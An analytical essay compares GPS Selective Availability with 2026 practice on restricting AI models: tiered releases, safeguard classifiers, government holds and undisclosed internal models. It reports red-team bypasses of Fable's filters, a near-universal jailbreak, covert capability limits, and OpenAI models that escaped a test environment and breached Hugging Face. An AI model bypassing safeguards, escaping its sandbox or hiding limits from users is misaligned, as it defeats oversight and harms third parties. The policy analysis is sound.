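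By 1995 commercial and government correction networks provided accuracy close to 1 metre across the United States and most of the populated world. The Pentagon argued that enemies would probably use the plain civilian signal, since using corrections took more skill, and that it could jam or destroy reference stations. The National Research Council thought this unrealistic. It said an enemy could install a small station in less than an hour and transmit in short, low-power bursts that were hard to find, and that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could do this. Russia's GLONASS satellites also offered an undegraded signal. The council concluded that relying on Selective Availability was a strategy that "will ultimately fail".

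### Paying to undo it

In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, awarded a $475 million contract to develop the Wide Area Augmentation System. Its ground stations would measure GPS errors across the country and send corrections to aircraft through other satellites. Porteous and Kaplan point out that the Department of Transportation was now paying to reverse errors that the Department of Defense was inserting. The Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Department of Defense, were also planning their own corrections.

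Selective Availability did not account for the full $475 million. The National Research Council found that even undegraded GPS would not have met the aviation agency's standards for reliability and for warning pilots of faults, so a system of this kind would still have been needed.

The armed forces depended on civilian equipment too. When the Gulf War began in 1991, they had only 550 portable military receivers of the main type, and soldiers asked their parents to post them commercial ones, which they taped to their vehicles. One popular model cost $3,000. Selective Availability had been built for wartime, but the government briefing paper records that the Pentagon set the false errors to zero in September 1990 for the operation and restored them on 1 July 1991, after the war. If that is right, both the soldiers and Iraq had full civilian accuracy during the largest war America fought while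 the policy was in force. Porteous and Kaplan write instead that Selective Availability did affect the soldiers' commercial receivers, and that the policy therefore handicapped America's own forces.

The policy also limited the market for GPS equipment. In an analysis for the National Research Council, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton forecast that sales of GPS receivers and systems between 1994 and 2004 would reach $42 billion with Selective Availability and $64 billion without it, a difference of about a third. The forecast covered only sales, not the wider benefit to users.

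### Why it ended in 2000

In a provision of the *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, Congress required the Pentagon to stop using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for, among other things, denying GPS to hostile forces by other means. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end the policy within a decade. He ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000, six years before that deadline (Clinton 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*).

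By then the military could jam the civilian signal in a war zone without affecting it elsewhere. Jamming also stopped an enemy from using differential corrections, which Selective Availability had never done.

Jamming the civilian signal also caused problems for American troops. The C/A and P(Y) codes share a central frequency, so a strong jammer could drown out both. Military receivers also usually locked on to the simple civilian code first and used it to find their place in the long military one, which they couldn't do if the civilian code was jammed. The lasting solution was M-Code, a new military signal that puts its power on either side of the central frequency. American receivers can pick up M-Code at the edges of the band while a jammer fills the middle. The first satellite able to broadcast M-Code was launched in 2005, so at first jamming had to replace Selective Availability without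 it. A ground control programme built to manage M-Code cost $6.3 billion before the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

The government did not resume degrading GPS after the attacks of September 2001. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, officials said in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* that they could prevent hostile use in a theatre of operations without disrupting civilians outside it. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the degradation feature.

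### Selling an older or lower-tier model

An AI company has more ways to weaken its public model than the Pentagon had to weaken GPS. The simplest is to withhold the new model and keep selling an older or smaller one. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but it sells them in tiers, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page allows a rough comparison. The newest model dates from 9 November 2026 and the older one from 1 September. Opus 5.5 is in a lower tier.

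| Test | Newest (Fable and Mythos 5.2) | Ten weeks older (Fable and Mythos 5.1) | Lower tier (Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scenarios | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Difficult programming | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| Paid remote work | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% |

The first three rows show the models with their safeguards off. If a government allowed the public to use only the older model, the hacking score of the best model available to them would fall by about 15 points, but they would also lose more than half of the newest model's ability at remote work. Scores on different tests are not strictly comparable, but withholding a whole model seems an imprecise way to restrict one skill.

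Users cannot get an older model to do something it was never able to do. But security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, a June 2026 WIRED report, that smaller, cheaper models could match Mythos and Fable with more sophisticated prompting, sometimes when several are used together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models supports part of this. On a test with widely used open-source software, the lower-tier Opus 5 found a flaw about as often as Mythos 5.1 (in 79.4% and 78.7% of trials, respectively), but Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting flaws. It gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. These tests did not use the elaborate setups Schneier had in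 mind, so they do not refute him, but they show that the size of the gap depends heavily on whether officials measure how well models find flaws or how well they exploit them.

### Limiting the computing behind each answer

A company could instead sell the full model and limit how much computing it uses on each query, which leaves the model less time to reason. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a model keep reasoning when it would have stopped, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. Anthropic's testers similarly prompted Mythos 5.1 to continue when it gave up early on a hacking benchmark that splits an attack into 16 steps, and the average number of steps it completed rose from 11.8 to 12.6.

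Those gains are modest, so a limit on computing might not weaken a model much unless it was severe. Users can also get round a limit on single queries by trying again. If a restricted model solves a problem in only 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. This works best when users can easily check the result, as with a program they can run. To prevent it, a company would have to limit each customer's total use and stop customers from opening more accounts. It cannot limit computing at all for an open-weight model.

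### Taking the knowledge out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and trained models of about 7 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models kept their other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the relevant material, the filtered models resisted far better than models protected after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

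A company has to filter training data before the expensive part of training, so it might have to train two models to give the government a complete one and the public a filtered one. It could save money by training the filtered model first and then training a copy on the missing material for the government. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses, but a model's hacking ability depends largely on ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

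Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is cheaper because one finished model can supply both versions, but it has proved much less durable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. Most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights, though the model no longer used it.

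That is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse to let customers retrain the model, and an outsider then has to question the model to recover the knowledge.

### Blocking the answers of a full model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for restricted use. Both have the same underlying model, but Anthropic filters Fable. It uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

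The September version, Fable 5.1, checks for hacking in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations and decides which to block. In Anthropic's tests, these checks caught requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The public therefore had the newest model for most purposes, but with a release lag on hacking.

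Unlike the hypothetical hospital described earlier, which lost almost nothing under degradation, a real hospital using Fable 5 would have lost a good deal at first, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the only alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while the company built more precise filters. In August, Anthropic cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, so that users could ask about symptoms and test results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

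Filters can also affect work outside the blocked subjects. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark to hacking safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. On a scientific benchmark in November, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 points.

Anthropic initially included some limits that users could not see, which AI researchers and developers called "secret sabotage". It withdrew them almost immediately, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible limits take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner. It apologised and made the affected requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.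 In one respect, hidden limits left users worse off than Selective Availability did. GPS users did not know their error at a given moment, but they could plan around it because the government had told them roughly how large it could be.

### How well the filters hold

Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The finding led to the export directive of 12 June. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming more often.

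Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets just past the boundary reaches only low-risk abilities. Widening this margin improves security but blocks more harmless requests from ordinary customers, and the company has already narrowed it. By September, Fable 5.1 would search source code for flaws for anyone, a task closely related to the one that had caused the trouble in June, but it still refused to search finished programs whose source code was unavailable.

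Outside testers have had limited success since then. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but the model never produced a complete working exploit by itself. The testers obtained exploits in four sessions, but each time a weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two. Anthropic calls bypassing the filters "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

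Tests like these are better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on its test, but a hostile intelligence service could spend years trying to get around the blocks. During a short test of the original Fable 5, Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked answers.

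### Does the GPS comparison hold?

Porteous and Kaplan liken Fable closely to Selective Availability because each gives the public a degraded service while the full ability remains underneath. They argue that Selective Availability lost its effect for reasons its designers could have foreseen. People tend to find ways to correct predictable errors in a signal that everyone receives.

The comparison with GPS is weaker when the filter works. A degraded GPS signal still contained the true measurement plus an error, so a receiver could subtract the error and recover the measurement. When Fable's classifier catches a request, Opus answers instead, and its answer contains nothing of what Fable would have written. The user has no error to subtract and can reach the full model only by keeping the classifier from detecting the request. A caught request is therefore closer to P(Y), where the public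 never gets the stronger product.

A differential GPS reference station also helped every receiver nearby, whatever the receiver was used for. Most bypasses of AI filters unlock only a narrow behaviour. The closest equivalent to differential GPS would be a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored the model at the end of June.

Anthropic can also counter workarounds in a way the Pentagon could not. GPS satellites only transmit, so nobody could tell which receivers were using corrections. Anthropic sees the requests, keeps them for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and had its new classifier ready less than three weeks after the directive. It would lose these advantages if someone stole the weights.

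Porteous and Kaplan recommend gradually replacing broad restrictions with targeted denial, which means checking who customers are, refusing known bad actors and monitoring use. Anthropic already does some of this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. But these programmes only control access to the stronger version, and everyone else still gets the broad filters. Targeted denial in the GPS sense would give everyone the full model and cut off only dangerous users, so the company would have to recognise them in time.

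Porteous and Kaplan also defend Selective Availability as a useful interim measure that gave the government time to develop jamming and M-Code. The record supports this only in part. In 1995, five years after the policy began, the National Research Council still found American countermeasures against hostile use of GPS inadequate, and it thought the military could learn to operate amid jamming in less than three years. The pressure to finish the replacement came largely from Congress and from Clinton's promise to end the degradation. Porteous and Kaplan cite no attack that the policy prevented, though a deterred attack might leave no evidence. They worry that the same delay is happening in AI, because research into longer-lasting safeguards proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project".

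They concede that the comparison has limits. The government built GPS and controlled every satellite, while private companies build AI models and no single office can restrict them all. GPS also stayed much the same for over a decade, while AI models improve almost monthly. By their count, more than a dozen developers are not far behind the leaders, so a user whom one company blocks may find the same ability elsewhere. In the Amazon case, an early example, every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

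## Who gets the stronger model first: American practice in 2026

In 2026 American officials could get early access to the strongest AI models only from the companies that built them, and the government twice delayed a release. For about four weeks in June and July, officials influenced which customers could use the strongest models on the market. The companies themselves decided on the later delays that are on the public record.

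### The queue in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the text published in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would stay below the threshold if it was poor at breaking into computers. The director of the NSA has to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA before designating a model as a covered frontier model. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored.

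Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. In section 2, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

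The government therefore comes first, trusted partners second and the public last. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start over the partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners may have a model before the public. An Associated Press story, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead described the 30 days as ending with public release. If a company planned to give its model to partners on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April. The order would allow public release in mid-May or in December.

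Section 3 lacks two features of the 2020 satellite rule. It has no foreign availability test, so a model could be covered even if a foreign one scored just as well. It also has no equivalent of that rule's temporary conditions for cases where officials find something alarming, so on paper the company can still go ahead when the 30 days end.

The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing covers only section 3, so it did not affect the Commerce Department's existing export powers. The department used those powers ten days later.

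The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of these models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order provided no new money. The Treasury was to lead a new clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, but had not specifically requested funding for it.

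### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban on foreign nationals applied to those inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

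The directive was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Americans lost access too, including the organisations in Project Glasswing that were using Mythos to defend their own networks.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Officials told Anthropic about it only verbally, and the company concluded that the concern was the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* adds that officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models.

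The directive responded to a weakness in a public model's safeguards, whereas the order signed ten days earlier concerns how capable a model is. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the directive.

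The government lifted the restrictions in steps. On 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which Anthropic described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to the America First Policy Institute, these organisations' foreign employees could use it too. The general public regained access to Fable 5, the version with the blocks, only on 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls.

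For five days, approved organisations had the restricted model while the public had neither version. This was the closest American practice came in 2026 to two tiers chosen by the government, although the public could still use Anthropic's older models. Government researchers also had some access during the suspension, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Anthropic's new safeguards before Fable 5 returned.

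When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it still did not decide alone who could use Mythos. It was coordinating with the government on restoring access for the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help them run tests.

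Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the British institute Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

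OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for the limits after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reports that officials wanted early access to frontier models to look for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse.

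About 20 customers got access, and OpenAI did not name them. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which would mean the company still controlled the list. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers.

The hold covered all three GPT-5.6 models, although only Sol was at the frontier. OpenAI described Terra, the mid-range model, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so for many customers the hold on Terra mostly meant missing a discount. But OpenAI also found that all three models became much better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so an official worried about cheap attacks would have had some reason to include the smaller ones.

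Sol had not reached the level OpenAI calls critical in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI justified the staged release partly by pointing out that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. The following week the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse required by the order. CNBC then reported that companies would need explicit government approval for each partner they admitted to programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin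 (2026) described this in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* as a shift in power from the companies to the government.

The claim about partner approval came from one anonymous source, and a White House official told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing partners. Section 3 covers that choice and gives developers a say in it. If CNBC's source was right, the administration had turned a joint choice into a veto within six weeks.

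### The framework that most developers have not read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in time for the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

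In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that only big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A large company can plan a release around the rules, but a smaller one has to prepare without knowing how officials will decide, even though it can ask the government whether its model is covered.

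In October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

One detail became public in August, when Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. If so, the review leaves out the American models that, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

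Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that once an open-weight model is released, people retrain it, compress it and connect it to other software, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days. He also thinks mandatory testing would favour large companies that can withstand the delay, and would help China by slowing American open models. He would rather test the systems people build from a model, because he thinks a model becomes dangerous when someone gives it passwords and a network connection.

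Testing the original model would establish a minimum for how dangerous its descendants are, because anyone who downloads the model gets at least its abilities. He is right that the test would not settle how dangerous those descendants are, but it would be the government's only chance to act before copies spread. The exemption matters little while American open-weight models stay below the threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how close they are because the threshold is classified.

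### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was much better at hacking. In August the company said Astra might reach the critical level, and it slowed the release to do more safety testing. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The critical rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated that highly.

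Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers were to keep access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

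Most customers therefore waited less time after launch than they had for GPT-5.6, which was less dangerous by OpenAI's own measure. This may be because the extra testing took place before the announcement, or because the government was better prepared by September. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA had tested Astra against its threshold.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would hold back its latest model for six weeks while it improved its defences against misuse and against the model taking unauthorised actions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also restricted how its own employees could use the model.

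| Model | Who held it back | For how long | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 14 days for the first approved organisations, from 12 June; longer for other partners | No customers until 26 June, then a set of American organisations |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 19 days for the public, from 12 June | No public customers; government researchers tested its safeguards |
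| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days from preview to clearance, from 26 June | About 20 customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Extra testing before launch, then some days after 3 September for most customers | Selected Daybreak organisations |
| Anthropic's model of late November | Anthropic | Six weeks from 30 November, possibly longer | Anthropic staff, with limits |

These release lags are short. The government's longest hold kept a model from the public for less than three weeks, while the temporary limits on satellite radar lasted three years. Officials showed no sign of wanting to withhold any of these models permanently. However, the table covers only announced delays, and models that companies use internally can stay secret for longer.

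### Undisclosed models

Every leading company has undisclosed models, which it has finished training but uses only internally. They are stronger than both the public models and the restricted ones, and the America First Policy Institute put them about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. They exist because preparing a model for customers takes weeks. Engineers have to train it to refuse harmful requests, build the systems to run it cheaply and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

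In the meantime, staff use these models for research and programming, including work on the next model. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its employees each produced eight times as much code as their average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. A company can therefore benefit from a new model well before the government or anyone else has access to it.

The executive order leaves out most of this period, because it counts the government's 30 days back from a planned release. If a company finished a model on 1 March, gave it to partners on 15 April and sold it to the public on 1 May, the government could get it on 16 March, 30 days before the partners but two weeks after the staff. If the company never planned to release the model, the 30 days would never begin. Developers may ask for an assessment of a model under development, but the order does not specify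 when they should ask or whether the government would then get access.

The June directive had a similar gap. It named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it did not apply to any stronger successor. According to reports cited by the institute, a successor finished training in late June, while the controls were still in force. Foreign employees who could not use Mythos 5 might therefore have been free to use a better model.

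A model can do damage before its release. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models with weakened refusals escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. A review that started 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent this.

The institute proposes three ways for the government to learn about undisclosed models. The simplest is to interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering them, so that agencies get access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark. This needs no new order, but a company could still decline. Alternatively, the president could require leading companies to hand such models over to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury. The least intrusive option is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on test scores, the computing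 power devoted to internal use and known security weaknesses. Officials would then know roughly what models existed but could not use them.

Mandatory access would give the government the strongest model as soon as the company's own staff had it. It would also be hard to run, because companies produce many intermediate versions of a model, and a rule triggered by each new best score could mean frequent submissions. A developer also cannot know its model's score on a classified benchmark until someone with access runs the test. The institute partly deals with this by including models that would probably qualify if tested.

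The case for mandatory access relies heavily on the danger of theft and disloyal employees. The institute estimates that Chinese nationals could make up as much as half of the researchers at leading AI companies, while Hendrycks and colleagues put the share at more than a tenth. The institute's case does not depend on the higher estimate, since one person with access could be enough.

Its estimate of a two-month lead is also nearly a year old. The institute thought restricted releases were probably widening the gap between what companies use and what they sell, and Anthropic's delay in November added six weeks to it for one model. But Anthropic is taking steps that reduce its advantage. It has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to that of employees, and is experimenting with a two-week wait before it uses a new model to train future ones.

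### Licensing in fact, or a limited review

Critics from different political camps argue that the United States now licenses AI models while denying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the voluntary programme a de facto licensing regime. Its main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to pass. In the paper's view, even the administration had not worked out what safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as strong as Mythos.

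Adam Conner makes a fuller case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that after the government forced one company's models off the market, every other developer had to treat its requests as threats. Two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and it released the model broadly only after the administration gave the go-ahead.

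Conner is most worried about favouritism. He suggests that under secret rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a company's model while letting a competitor's through. He does not claim that either has happened.

The administration says companies take part by choice. OpenAI also described its own participation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Oktenli defends the framework as a way to find dangerous abilities without requiring federal approval for software releases. The America First Policy Institute also supports the order and the export controls, and mainly wants the government to have more information.

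OpenAI cooperated with the limits on GPT-5.6 but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Some of Trump's allies also objected. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the strongest models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

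Whether this is licensing depends on what would happen if a company refused, and no company is known to have done so. For June and July, Conner's description fits the evidence better than the administration's. The government stopped one release by order and another by request, both resumed after officials agreed, and Lutnick himself used the word "approve".

The evidence since then is weaker. Astra's release and Anthropic's November delay look like company decisions, which suggests that the summer's events may have been an improvised response to a few alarming months. But if officials had privately asked for a delay under the unpublished framework, it could have looked much the same to outsiders.

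Even viewed as licensing, the practice lacked the features that make a licence predictable. An aircraft maker knows which tests it must pass and can challenge a refusal. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators asked for similar clarity on 3 August. They asked how officials tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability, how a company can submit evidence or appeal, and whether officials had used the prospect of export controls to get a model changed. They requested an answer within 30 days and argued that a workable process would need a law.

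### Bills that would let the government block a release

Several critics of the June directive want the government to have a power of this kind, with limits. Anthropic supports a legal process for blocking unsafe releases if it is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that new legislation could let a federal AI centre decide when to pause the training and release of models until developers have matching safeguards.

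Congress was considering three major proposals in early December, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan had complained in June that officials were deciding "company by company" who got access. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, one of the five who signed the August letter, would create a full licensing system by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model.

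The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see undisclosed models much earlier than the current order allows, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the 2026 pace, companies would release several generations of models in that time.

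## Keeping secret research ahead of open research: government and commercial cryptography

The delays of 2026 kept AI models from the public for weeks. In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, American and British agencies kept some discoveries secret for years, until outside researchers made them independently. The United States also limited the strength of codes in exported products, but had dropped most of those limits by 2000. It now allows published codes to protect even top secret data.

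### Secret ciphers and published ones

A cipher is a procedure, or algorithm, for scrambling a message with a secret number called a key. Computers store the key as a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Unless the cipher has a flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one.

A good cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key is secret. The NSA still preferred to hide its algorithms as well. *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015) covers the agency's reasons, which come from a history written for its own staff in 1981, more of which became public in late 2015. The NSA could show only that a cipher resisted every attack its own people had thought of. Soviet codebreakers might think of others, but they would struggle to begin without knowing how the cipher worked. The NSA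 knew this because Soviet secrecy had delayed or defeated its own attempts to read Soviet traffic. The agency also didn't want to show other countries how to improve codes it hoped to break.

The American government sorts encryption equipment into four types. The definitions below come from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, or CNSS, which sets policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems.

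| Type | What it protects | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | The NSA, which also approves the algorithms |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified national security information | The NSA |
| 3 | Other sensitive government or commercial information | Civilian evaluators, using published standards |
| 4 | Whatever the buyer likes | Nobody in government |

Type 1 equipment often used secret algorithms. The NSA calls its current set Suite A. In 2009 the NSA wrote that it would never release these algorithms and that they protected some especially sensitive information, a small share of the total.

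### An attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Otherwise a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a withdrawal, and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 and published in full.

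IBM did not publish its reasons for designing DES as it did. Seventeen years later, one of the designers explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). He revealed that the team had known about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, as early as 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had withheld its reasons because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced America's advantage over other countries.

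The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key by flipping each message bit where the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the messages 1011 and 1001, which differ only in the third bit, become 1101 and 1111, which also differ only in the third bit. The attacker therefore knows how the results differ without knowing the key.

DES then passes the bits through eight lookup tables, each of which turns six bits into four. For a given input difference, some output differences are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a certain input difference produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker assumes the most likely difference at each step through 16 rounds of scrambling. When the final difference matches the prediction, the attacker can use it to work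 out part of the key.

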